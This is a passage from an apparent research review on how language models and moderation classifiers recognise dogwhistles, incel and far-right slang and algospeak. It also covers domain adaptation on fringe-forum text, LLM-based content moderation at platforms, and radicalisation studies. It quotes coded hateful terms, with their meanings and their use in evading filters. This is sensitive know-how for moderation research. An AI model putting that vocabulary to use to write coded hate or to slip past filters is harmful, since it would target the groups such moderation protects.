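GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asked plainly what a term meant, it gave the covert meaning in 8.5 per cent of its answers. This rose to 29.6 per cent when the prompt included the word "secretly", 43.7 per cent when it included a definition of a dogwhistle, and 54.3 per cent when it included both. Neither addition contains information about the particular term, so GPT-3 must have already learned many covert meanings that it did not give when asked plainly, although a prompt that mentions a secret meaning also makes lucky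 guesses more likely. The ten posts in *IYKYK* differ from these additions because they contain new information about the word.

GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 56.0 per cent of its answers about dogwhistles from mainstream politics, but in only 29.4 per cent of its answers about those from the internet. When the team asked it to list dogwhistles, it produced 69.4 per cent of the political ones in the glossary but only 12.9 per cent of the online ones. Filtering out forum text would produce such a gap, but so would decades of public discussion of phrases like "law and order" by reporters and political scientists.

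Mendelsohn and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 had learned the meanings of coded terms from extremists' posts or from articles that exposed them. They proposed an experiment that would control whether a model's training data contained such articles. Their glossary would be of limited use for measuring what a model can learn only from forum text, because they built it from research, journalism and wikis, where outsiders had already explained every term.

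The team also tested Perspective by filling 237 hateful sentence templates with slurs, dogwhistles or ordinary names for a group. Sentences with dogwhistles received much lower toxicity scores than the others. As a filter, Perspective would therefore tend to make the same error as a word list, keeping coded hateful sentences while removing openly hateful ones.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find dogwhistles in 100 sentences from Reddit, the US Congress and the 2023 glossary. Half of the sentences contained a dogwhistle, and another quarter used a dogwhistle term innocently. The team gave the same sentences to 62 paid crowdworkers, who chose their answers from lists. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For these results, the models' prompts included a few worked examples.

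| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a dogwhistle is present | 66.8 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Identify it | 49.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| Define it | 47.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

Both models beat the crowdworkers on every task, so a model with gaps in its knowledge may still be more useful to a moderation team than an untrained person. In some cases, the models correctly answered that a sentence contained coded language because they detected other provocative language in it, but they missed the code itself.

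Results improved when Kruk and colleagues supplied the coded meaning and asked only which sentences used it. They ran GPT-4 several times and kept only the answers that never changed. Up to 96.2 per cent of the sentences marked as coded were correctly identified, but this method missed more of the coded uses. A glossary in the prompt can therefore partly make up for missing training data, if someone keeps the glossary current.

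The researchers used this method to label 16,550 coded uses, then checked 400 by hand. About 85 per cent matched the glossary's meaning. In some of the rest, the meaning had shifted, as when Reddit users applied "terrorists", which the glossary lists as anti-Muslim, to liberals. Most of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a congresswoman's warning that the campaign against terrorism could become a war against Islam. A moderation system that made this mistake would punish people for objecting to a dogwhistle.

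### Filtering, refusals and old data

De Kock and colleagues suggest that models handle extremist language poorly partly because developers remove toxic text before training. They did not test this. They had no matched models trained with and without such text, and they did not search any model's training corpus for the words it got wrong.

Refusals can explain only part of the team's results. Llama declined to define only a few words, mostly with the shortest prompt, which did not mention that the question was part of research on extremism. Llama's response to the film post does not look like a refusal either, since it was a detailed but wrong translation. Still, the team tested only assistants, and post-training may have taught them to give vague answers to some questions.

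Refusals and guardrails were more noticeable in the dogwhistle tests. Google's interface blocked some of Gemini's answers even after Kruk and colleagues had turned off the adjustable safety settings, and Mixtral sometimes replied that it could not do the task. Sentences containing "terrorists", "groomers" or "fatherless" often caused this.

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that "uncensored" models, which have had little safety training, classified 64.1 per cent of hate speech examples correctly, compared with 69.0 per cent for models with more safety training. This result does not support the idea that safety training hides much of what models know about hateful language, because models with less of it should then recognise such language better. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, and classifying hate speech is a different skill from defining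 slang.

Old training data cannot explain the worst errors reported in *IYKYK*, because Rodger's attack took place ten years before Meta released Llama 3.3 and the Klan's acronyms are much older. Old data may explain some of the other errors, since the word lists draw on posts from 2018 to 2024 and *IYKYK* does not report results for old and new words separately.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) made that separation for Korean. They collected 4,271 new Korean words, dated each one, and tested 21 models on words from before and after the end of each model's training data. A model had to define a word either with no context or after reading one sentence that used it. The table gives the percentage of definitions that were fully correct.

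| Model | Older words, no context | Older words, one sentence | Newer words, no context | Newer words, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 45.2 | 7.1 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 70.0 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 71.9 | 25.8 | 51.8 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7 | 51.7 | 11.1 | 31.2 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11.1 | 31.4 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

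The age of the data matters, since the proprietary models defined older words about three times as often as newer ones. They could define some newer words without context, probably by working out the meaning from the word's parts, as Llama did with "looksmaxx". Some of the words may also be older than their listed dates.

The failures on older words are more relevant to filtering. On average, the proprietary models could not fully define about two-thirds of them, even though the words were in use before the training data ended. The collection includes harmless expressions that no toxicity filter would target, such as one for a sudden awkward silence. Informal new words are evidently hard to learn even when they are not filtered out. Llama would therefore probably have made some of its errors on incel slang even with an unfiltered corpus. However, the words in this collection are Korean, which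 is harder than English for models trained mainly on English.

The Korean results also help explain how context improves definitions. When a model could not define a word without context, adding one sentence produced a correct definition in 39.8 per cent of cases for older words and 25.8 per cent for newer ones. If context only allowed the model to infer a meaning, the two figures should be similar. The gap suggests that the sentence sometimes helped the model recall a meaning it had partly learned. However, Kim and colleagues did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the older words may have been easier to infer. If context also helped the model recall incel slang, part of the improvement from 44.7 to 90.3 per cent came from knowledge that remained after whatever filtering Meta did.

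### Youth slang and algospeak in newer tests

Models have improved greatly since *IYKYK*. GPT-4o scored 22.1 per cent on older Korean words presented without context, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.5 per cent, although the word sets differ somewhat because the models' training data ended at different times. Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on the Incels.is and Stormfront lists, which the team shares only with verified researchers. The tests from 2025 and 2026 cover milder kinds of coded language.

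In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) studied the slang of people born from 2010 onwards. They collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos, and tested four models, 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what an expression means, how its meaning changes with the setting, and whether it can be harmful.

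| Question | Young users | Moderators | Parents | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Setting | 96.0 | 45.0 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Harm | 92.0 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adults whose job is to protect these users. Everyone except the young users did much worse at recognising harm than at explaining meanings. "Let him cook", for instance, can be sincere praise for a skilled player or mockery of a bad one. Toxicity filtering is unlikely to have caused this weakness, because the expression contains nothing that a filter would catch, and the human moderators, who had not learned from filtered text, had the same difficulty.

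The young users' lead is probably exaggerated. They saw screenshots of the platforms, while the models' prompts contained only the expression and a general question about it. The correct answers also came from interpretations that young users had approved. The models might have done considerably better with a real conversation in the prompt, as Llama did with incel posts.

Algospeak is wording that people adopt to get past moderation software, such as "unalive" for "kill". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) distinguishes it from the language of a hidden community because its users want a broad audience to understand them. This limits how far they can disguise a message, since a spelling strange enough to get past every filter would also confuse most readers. Incels writing for one another don't have this limit, so a model could interpret algospeak well and still misread "roping". Algospeak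 is also more likely to survive in a training corpus, since people use it to avoid the words that filters look for.

Chinese customers use a similar technique in online reviews. The title of *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) translates one example, which apparently works because the Chinese for "newspaper" sounds like "not good" said quickly. The researchers gave several models a definition and examples of coded language, then asked whether each review contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had the highest precision. The best choice for a moderation team depends on whether it has enough staff to check the false alarms.

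## Moderation classifiers retrained on fringe-forum text

Besides putting forum posts in a prompt, researchers can train a model on them. In this method, called domain adaptation, they continue training an existing model on text from a fringe forum and check whether it gets better at a task such as detecting hate speech. This can serve as a restoration test, because if the added text improves the model, the text held something the model lacked.

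The known tests use encoders, small language models that read a whole passage at once and convert it into numbers that a classifier uses to predict a label. An encoder can't chat or define a slang word, but it costs little to run on millions of posts.

### From hidden words to labels

Adaptation begins with masked-word training. The training software hides some words in each post, and the model guesses them from the surrounding words. As in pretraining, the software then adjusts the model to make the right word more probable. If the software hides "gymcel" in "You should gymcel to looksmaxx", a general-purpose encoder might guess "learn" or "try". After training on thousands of incel posts, the encoder should give "gymcel" more probability. The posts don't need labels, so a researcher can use millions of them.

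The researcher then adds a small classifier to the encoder and fine-tunes both on a few thousand labelled posts, as in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues. The researcher fine-tunes the original encoder in the same way, so a consistent gap between the two versions on new posts should come from the forum text.

### HateBERT and the banned subreddits

Caselli, Basile and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *HateBERT* (2021). They took BERT, an encoder that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, and continued its training on 1.48 million Reddit messages from 2012 to 2015. All the messages came from communities that Reddit had banned for hosting or promoting offensive, abusive or hateful material. The retraining took 18 days on a single graphics processor.

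The team collected messages from whole communities because searching for profanities would have missed useful ones. Only about 17 per cent of the messages contained a word from the team's list of strongly offensive terms. A filter that checked each message against a word list would therefore have kept most of this text, whereas blocking the communities' addresses would have removed all of it.

Retraining changed how the model completed "Women are". BERT's top prediction was "excluded", while HateBERT's top three were all insults about intelligence. The team then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

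| Test | What the model must detect | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | Any offensive language, including swearing | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants or women | 48.0 | 51.6 |

HateBERT's gain on OffensEval is no larger than the variation between runs. On AbusEval, which applies narrower labels to the same tweets, it gained 3.8 points. The banned communities' text apparently helped the model separate abuse of a target from swearing, a distinction that matters to moderators.

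The benefit did not always carry over to other data. When Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT on one data set and tested them on another, HateBERT did better in four of six combinations, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. But after fine-tuning on HatEval, it did about three points worse than BERT on each of the other two data sets. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), which compares models on several hate speech data sets, also shows no consistent lead for HateBERT.

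It is also hard to know how much of HateBERT's gain came from the abuse in its training text. Its developers point out that retraining shifted BERT towards both social media language and abusive language. Harmless Reddit comments might have produced part of the gain, but the team did not train a version on them.

### Adding Incels.is and Stormfront

The second half of *IYKYK*, whose word tests the previous section described, partly avoids this problem. Its encoder, XLM-T, had already been trained on social media text, 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages. The team continued the encoder's masked-word training on about 9 million posts from Incels.is, about 9 million from Stormfront, or both sets, then fine-tuned each version to detect radical content.

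The labelled posts came from Counter, a data set that Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Dataset Creation*. A contractor collected posts from sources including Facebook, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan, using keywords linked to political events. The set has 2,650 English posts, which are mostly far-right, as well as posts in French and Arabic. Each post has a five-level "Call for Action" label for how strongly it encourages specific actions, and a six-level "Radicalization Level" label that runs from neutral content through radical views and dehumanising language to calls for action against others.

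The table gives macro-F1 for the English posts, averaged over five runs. In the columns marked "with ideology", the model also learned to predict each post's ideology during fine-tuning. The last two columns show results from a separate test on hateful tweets about immigrants and women.

| Added text | Call for Action | Call for Action, with ideology | Radicalization Level | Radicalization Level, with ideology | Hate: immigrants | Hate: women |
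|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 65.1 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Incels.is | 68.1 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 68.3 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Both | 66.7 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Forum text usually helped, with statistically significant gains over the encoder without it in 17 of 24 comparisons across both radical-content tasks and all the fine-tuning arrangements. The largest gain was 5.2 points, for Radicalization Level with Incels.is text and ideology prediction. Among the English Counter results, the one exception to the improvement was Stormfront text alone, which lowered the Call for Action score from 64.6 to 63.8.

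The effects on hate speech detection were small and depended on the target. Stormfront text raised the score for tweets about immigrants by 1.1 points and did not change the score for tweets about women. Incels.is text raised the score for tweets about women by 1.1 points and lowered the score for tweets about immigrants by about one point. If the encoder had only needed more exposure to informal writing, text from either forum should have improved both scores. The pattern suggests that each forum's text contained useful information about the people its members attack, although *IYKYK* reports no significance test for these differences.

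On French posts, training on forum text barely changed the basic Call for Action score and lowered the basic Radicalization Level score by 1.7 to 3.9 points. The forums' posts are mainly in English, so what the encoder learned seems to depend more on English wording than on a general sense of radical talk.

### How much a few points are worth

Riabi and colleagues report that the unadapted encoder's Call for Action score had a spread of 2.0 points across five runs. If the other versions varied as much, two averages would have to differ by about 2.4 points to be statistically significant on the usual one-sided test. The 3.5-point gain from Incels.is text meets that threshold, but many smaller differences between the two forums would not.

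Adding the ideology task raised the Stormfront version's Call for Action score from 63.8 to 68.3 and lowered the Incels.is version's from 68.1 to 66.5, which reversed their order. A developer could not safely conclude from these scores that either forum's text is better.

The test set is also small, at 530 posts (a fifth of 2,650), so a gain of 3.5 points is very roughly 19 more correct labels. The labels are uncertain too. When two linguists relabelled a large sample of the English posts, agreement between annotators was 0.13 for Call for Action and 0.26 for Radicalization Level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had encouraged the linguists to use their own judgement, which probably lowered the figures.

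Changing the test labels can affect a classifier's score far more than domain adaptation on forum text does. Riabi and colleagues trained a French model on the contractor's labels, and it scored 65.7 when tested against those labels. It scored 13 to 15 points lower, at 50.3 and 52.6, against two sets that combined several annotators' labels.

### Why incel posts helped with far-right posts

Incels.is text gave the largest gain on the basic Call for Action task, although the English posts in Counter are mostly far-right. *IYKYK* attributes the benefit of mixed sources to linguistic features that radical communities share. For example, incel and far-right forums both dehumanise outsiders, so an encoder that has learned dehumanising language from incel posts may more easily recognise it in a post about migrants.

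The two ideologies also overlap somewhat. The incel words in the study include "caucasoids", "angloids" and "rightoids", so Incels.is members evidently discuss race and politics as well as women. Some of the benefit of training on an "unrelated" forum may therefore have come from related posts.

Style could also explain part of the result. Incels.is posts are generally shorter and more recent than Stormfront's. If Counter's social media posts are more like those on Incels.is, then Incels.is would be better training data regardless of what its members believed. To separate these explanations, a researcher could retrain the same encoder on 9 million posts from a harmless forum, matched for length and date. Neither the HateBERT study nor the one by De Kock's team included such a control.

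The control matters because retraining a model on almost any specialised kind of writing can help. Caselli and colleagues cite similar retrained encoders for biomedicine, finance and law, fields whose text nobody had filtered out as toxic. Retraining on forum text may have helped their model for the same reason that retraining on contracts helps a legal one.

A restoration test also cannot show why the text was missing. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain few posts from banned subreddits, so it would have lacked that language even without toxicity filtering. The results in *IYKYK* show that an encoder can benefit from forum text, but not that filtering caused its weakness. They also don't establish how much of this language a modern chatbot lacks, since chatbots train on far more varied text than these encoders did.

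### What platforms now use

Many platforms are replacing classifiers built on encoders like HateBERT with large language models whose prompts include the moderation rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setup in which the prompt combines an instruction, a policy and the content, and the model estimates the probability that the content breaks the policy. A platform can then change its rules by editing the policy text instead of labelling new examples and retraining a classifier.

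Meta is making this change on the largest scale. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that the company would rely less on contractors. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already taken over about half of all requests for human review. Meta expects AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

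Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the new systems as able to understand niche subcultures, code words and slang. Its example is a fake sports shop that the software caught because of its low prices and odd web address. The published test results cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but not extremist slang, so outsiders cannot check the claim most relevant to fringe communities.

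The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things language models handle poorly in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It also expects benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for human reviewers. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the new systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that its systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 per cent more violations. Both figures are averages, so results on rare slang could still be poor.

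### Missed threats and wrongly flagged speech

A moderation system can flag a harmless post or miss a harmful one, and missing a harmful post written in coded language can be very dangerous. A model that misreads "going ER" and "roping", as Llama 3.3 did, could leave a threat of mass murder online or overlook a user who is talking about suicide. At Meta, staff still decide when to inform the police, but they may never see a post that the software has classified as harmless.

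Wrongly flagging posts silences people, often members of the groups that moderation is supposed to protect. Even a low error rate affects many people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced in a quarter, which could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. The figure doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were wrong, or whose posts they were.

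Current software can handle in-group speech, such as reclaimed slurs, very badly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur to demean or in a reclaimed way, such as to express pride or friendship. Agreement between the models and the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

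About 59 per cent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the models did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, a specialist safety model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts, but a platform that adopted it for social media would get the same result. Most of the models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

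The definitions often changed a model's explanation more than its judgement. The F1 of ShieldGemma, Google's specialist model, rose from 45 to 64, mainly because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones. Written rules can allow reclaimed use, but the model still has to recognise it. Incel slang poses the same difficulty, since a policy against threats doesn't help a model that doesn't know "ER" can be one.

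More text from a community might help with that recognition, but HateBERT was retrained only on text from communities that Reddit had banned, where a slur is more likely to be an attack. Retraining on such text could make a model better at detecting hostility but also more likely to flag a minority's own use of a slur. Neither retraining study tested for this.

### General models against specialists

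Specialist moderation models such as Meta's Llama Guard are language models fine-tuned to recognise prohibited content. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) attributes their development to the need to follow a policy strictly and to the cost and delay of using larger models. This extra training did not make them better than general-purpose models at moderating ordinary social media posts.

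Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models Bluesky's moderation policy. The table shows the results on 1,000 random posts. Llama 4 is the general model behind Llama Guard 4, and Mistral is the general counterpart of Shieldstral.

| System | Type | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
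| Bluesky's own system | Software and human moderators | 100 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | General | 55 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 | General | 42 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 | General | 31 | 58 | 41 |
| Llama 4 | General | 30 | 83 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialist | 16 | 50 | 24 |
| Mistral | General | 22 | 88 | 35 |
| Shieldstral | Specialist | 7 | 96 | 13 |

Both specialist models did much worse than their general-purpose counterparts. Llama Guard 4 scored 14 with its built-in rules and 24 when given Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, which is designed to follow whatever policy a platform supplies, found nearly all the harmful posts but also flagged about a third of all the posts it was given.

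A classifier with a higher F1 can still wrongly remove more harmless posts. In the random sample, 27 in every 1,000 posts were harmful. Bluesky's system caught about three of them and flagged no harmless posts, while Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 but also flagged about 15 harmless posts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the flags are used. A human reviewer could quickly clear the 15 posts, whereas automatic deletion would silence their authors.

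The Bluesky results also provide little evidence about coded language, because they combine every kind of harm, including nudity and graphic images, and the models received each post without the conversation around it. Bluesky uses software to label sexual content, graphic media and self-harm, but leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats, the categories in which a subculture's slang matters most, to human moderators.

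Past decisions can also supply what a written policy leaves out. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary instructions but return only a choice or a score. For each post, they retrieved the five most similar earlier posts and showed the model how moderators had ruled on them. Jev generally improved, and matched or beat specialised systems on several benchmarks. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at separating those that broke the rules from those that didn't.

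Large models given a policy now at least match specialist classifiers on general moderation, and often beat them. It is unknown whether they also beat an encoder retrained on a fringe forum, because nobody appears to have tested a 2026 model and a retrained encoder on the same extremist text. *IYKYK* tested its chatbots on vocabulary and its encoder on radical posts, so its results can't be used to rank the two approaches.

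Small models are still cheaper for the first pass over a platform's posts. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full Bluesky policy in its prompt. At that speed, checking 100 billion posts in a quarter would take more than 15,000 copies of the setup running continuously. A platform could use a retrained encoder to send only suspicious posts to a larger model, but any coded threats the encoder missed would not reach the larger model.

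## Studies of radicalisation and changing language

A moderation classifier usually assesses one post at a time, but people radicalise over months. In *Unifying the Extremes*, Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) traced one Reddit user's radicalisation. Five months before joining an incel community, the user wrote with mild anxiety and frustration about dating. Soon after joining, the user's posts showed envy and resentment. Three or four months later, the user blamed society and had replaced "girl" with "females" and then "femoids". After six to ten months, the posts were vengeful and violent.

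A change in a person's language shows only across a series of posts. A classifier could label each post correctly, passing the early ones and flagging the late ones, without detecting that one person wrote them all. Even graded labels, such as Counter's Radicalization Level, apply to individual posts rather than people. To follow the change, a researcher or a model needs each post's author, date and community, and often the posts it replies to.

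### Before and after joining

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they often use a person's first post in an extremist community as a marker of radicalisation. Habib, Srinivasan and Nithyanand (2022), in *Making a Radical Misogynist*, did this for the manosphere, the network of anti-feminist communities that includes incels. From January 2015 to August 2020, they followed about 12,700 Reddit users who had often discussed feminism, for or against it. Each month they measured eight "warning behaviours" taken from checklists psychologists use to assess extremists. They then matched each user who joined the manosphere with one who never joined and whose scores had been similar up to that point. The table shows how much the joiners differed from their matches afterwards.

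| Warning behaviour | Measure | Difference after joining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Posts with a keyword about feminism | +65 |
| Toxicity | Posts that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more | +24 |
| Anger | Angry words | +19 |
| Out-group | "They" and similar words | +10.8 |
| Power | Words about power | +6.9 |
| Negative outlook | Posts with negative sentiment | +6.5 |
| Grievance | Words about grievances | +4 |
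| In-group | "We" and similar words | −3.4 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The largest, in fixation, is the easiest to explain without a change in views. The keywords include "redpill" and "hypergamy", so anyone who discussed a manosphere board's usual subjects there would score higher. The increases in toxicity and anger are harder to dismiss, but pairing only removes differences that were visible in earlier posts. A painful break-up, for example, could make someone both angrier and more likely to join.

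In other research, much of the change came before users' first post. Lahnala and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. They compared users' posts with 89 statements from questionnaires on extremism and related traits, and condensed the results into scores for 11 traits. Among 82 future incel users, these scores rose in the months before joining and then levelled off. *The Angry Echo Chamber*, which covers three months of comments on an incel forum, also reports that members were already angry and already used incel vocabulary when they arrived. Their anger and their use of this vocabulary rose at first and then levelled off.

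In *The Radicalization Pipeline*, Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026) examined 195 of the most active members of r/Incels. After joining, these users became more toxic across Reddit, as measured by Perspective. HateBERT, however, detected more hate speech in the threads they started but less in their comments. Differences between the tools may partly explain the disagreement. HateBERT was trained on messages posted no later than 2015, while r/Incels lasted until 2017, so it may have missed some of the later slang.

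Both studies also tried to predict who would join. Lahnala and colleagues' classifier had a better than 60 per cent chance of ranking a future incel above an ordinary user as early as ten months ahead, and about a 90 per cent chance at three to four months. Bertani and colleagues also report high accuracy, but they tested on equal numbers of future members and other users, while their full data contained 195 future members and 293,098 other users. In the full data, a classifier that caught 90 per cent of future members and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else would flag about 175 people correctly and 29,300 wrongly.

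### Shared words and shared threads

*A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (2024) treats the use of incel terms as a proxy for radicalisation, because people who use them signal that they belong to the group and share its outlook. In earlier work on extremist groups, early adoption of a group's jargon predicted later signs of radicalisation, but the proxy is imperfect because jargon use also increased with how much a person posted.

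The author of that earlier work then combined vocabulary with social ties. For *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (de Kock, 2024), she used 4.35 million Reddit posts from April to December 2018. They came from 50 manosphere, mental health and anti-manosphere boards. For each month, the system builds two tables with one row per user. Table *A* records how often the user posted in the same threads as each other user. Table *C* records which uncommon words the user favoured. The system then looks for short lists of numbers for users (*U*), their contacts (*V*) and words (*W*) that approximately reproduce both tables:

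*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ and *C* ≈ *UW*ᵀ.

The same *U* has to reproduce both tables, so two users end up close together if they mix with the same people and use similar words. The system also penalises large jumps between months, which gives each user a continuous path that the system can extend into the future.

To test these paths, de Kock predicted how much users would post in each community in the following month. The score is the share of user pairs ranked in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. For incel communities, the full system scored 0.764, but only 0.634 without the record of who posted with whom. Adding that record raised the score less on average, from 0.674 to 0.717, and simpler versions did better than the full system for men's rights activists and pickup artists. For incels, at least, a model given only each user's words would lack much of the available evidence.

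The system also tracks how words change. "Kavanaugh" suddenly became more relevant to men's rights users in autumn 2018, after the press reported a sexual assault accusation against the American judge Brett Kavanaugh. Some users coined "Kavanaughs" for men falsely accused of rape. To compare levels of violence, de Kock measured how close each group of users lay to 39 words such as "kill". Incel groups lay closest on average, and within each branch of the manosphere, smaller groups tended to lie closer than larger ones. The measure ignores context, though, so men's rights users may have scored highly because they discuss accusations of assault.

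This system learned about users and words from the posts themselves, so it had no pretrained knowledge of incels to lose. A researcher with a large archive can therefore study movement between communities without a language model that can interpret the forum. Filtering matters more when researchers use a general model to interpret the posts.

### GPT-4 as a reader of incel posts

Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label violent language in forum posts. In May 2023 they collected 6.9 million posts by 11,774 users of Incels.is. Two people labelled a random sample of 3,028 posts as non-violent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent. They counted derogatory language as violent, as well as threats, and recorded whether the violence was aimed at a particular person, a group or the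 poster. The models then labelled the same posts.

The first prompt told the model to act as a forum moderator and defined the categories. Results improved significantly when the team added that the posts came from an incel forum. The researchers then looked for patterns in the model's errors, showed it those errors and asked it for advice on the prompt. The study's preprint, *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024), reproduces several versions of the prompt, some of which listed "foid" and "ER" as terms to watch for. The final version dropped the list but still told the model to pay special attention to incel-specific language, and it used "foid" in an example of explicit violence.

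The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two people was 0.69 in the article's results but 0.65 in its abstract. GPT-3.5's agreement with each of them was about 0.4. GPT-4's scores depended on how many posts it received in one request, as these figures from the preprint show.

| Posts per request | Non-violent (%) | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) | Kappa, coder A | Kappa, coder B |
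|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 28 | 14 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 62 | 26 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 70 | 21 | 9 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 82 | 16 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two people | 70 | 22 | 7 | | |

The headline scores of 0.54 and 0.62 come from different settings. The team used 50 posts per request for the rest of the study, which gave 0.52 and 0.61. They also refined the prompt on the same posts they used to measure agreement, so GPT-4 might do somewhat worse on new ones.

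Even so, GPT-4, a general commercial model, came fairly close to human agreement on a forum that outsiders often misread. This is evidence against a severe loss, because the result would be surprising if filtering had removed nearly everything GPT-4 could have learned about incel language. Matter and colleagues found GPT-4 very effective at recognising incel terms, and they think its training data probably included them. Their examples include "ER", which Llama 3.3 misinterpreted in the tests by de Kock's team.

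The result doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because the prompt included the posts' source and directed GPT-4 to the slang. A model can also label a post correctly without understanding every word. In the prompt's example, "the stupid foid should be punished", the hostility is obvious even to a reader who has never seen "foid". GPT-4 was less stable on implicit violence, which is a harder test. Its share of implicit labels fell from 14 to 2 per cent as the requests grew longer. GPT-4's pretraining corpus is not public, so the study can't link the errors to missing text.

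GPT-4 then labelled another 45,611 posts, at a cost of about $66 including all the trials. It found explicit violence in 18.1 per cent and implicit violence in 3.8 per cent. Violent language increased slightly over the forum's five years, but Matter and colleagues found no significant change over the years since a user's first post. When users returned after a break, their violent language rose slightly over the following hour, 6 hours, 12 hours, week, two weeks and 30 days, but not over the following day or 180 days. The team suggests the one-day exception may be due to chance.

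These trends are not robust. The preprint, which used 30,000 machine-labelled posts, reported that users' posts became more violent over several years, mostly after the first year, but the larger sample did not reproduce this. According to the published abstract, targeted violence decreased, but according to the results section, it increased across the forum. With only about four labelled posts per user, the team could not follow individuals closely. GPT-4 labelled each post separately and the researchers then put the posts in order, so the study did not test whether GPT-4 could recognise radicalisation in a user's history.

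A trend this small is also reliable only if GPT-4 was equally accurate for every year. If members replaced a violent expression with one that GPT-4 didn't recognise as violent, violent language on the forum would appear to fall.

### New slang and old training data

Old training data can lack a forum's newer slang even if unfiltered. De Kock cites research showing that the manosphere coins terms faster than other extremist groups, and also cites a lexicon with more than 36 hateful new words for women. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of English hate speech, describes how classifiers trained on older text also become less accurate as everyday words turn into veiled slurs.

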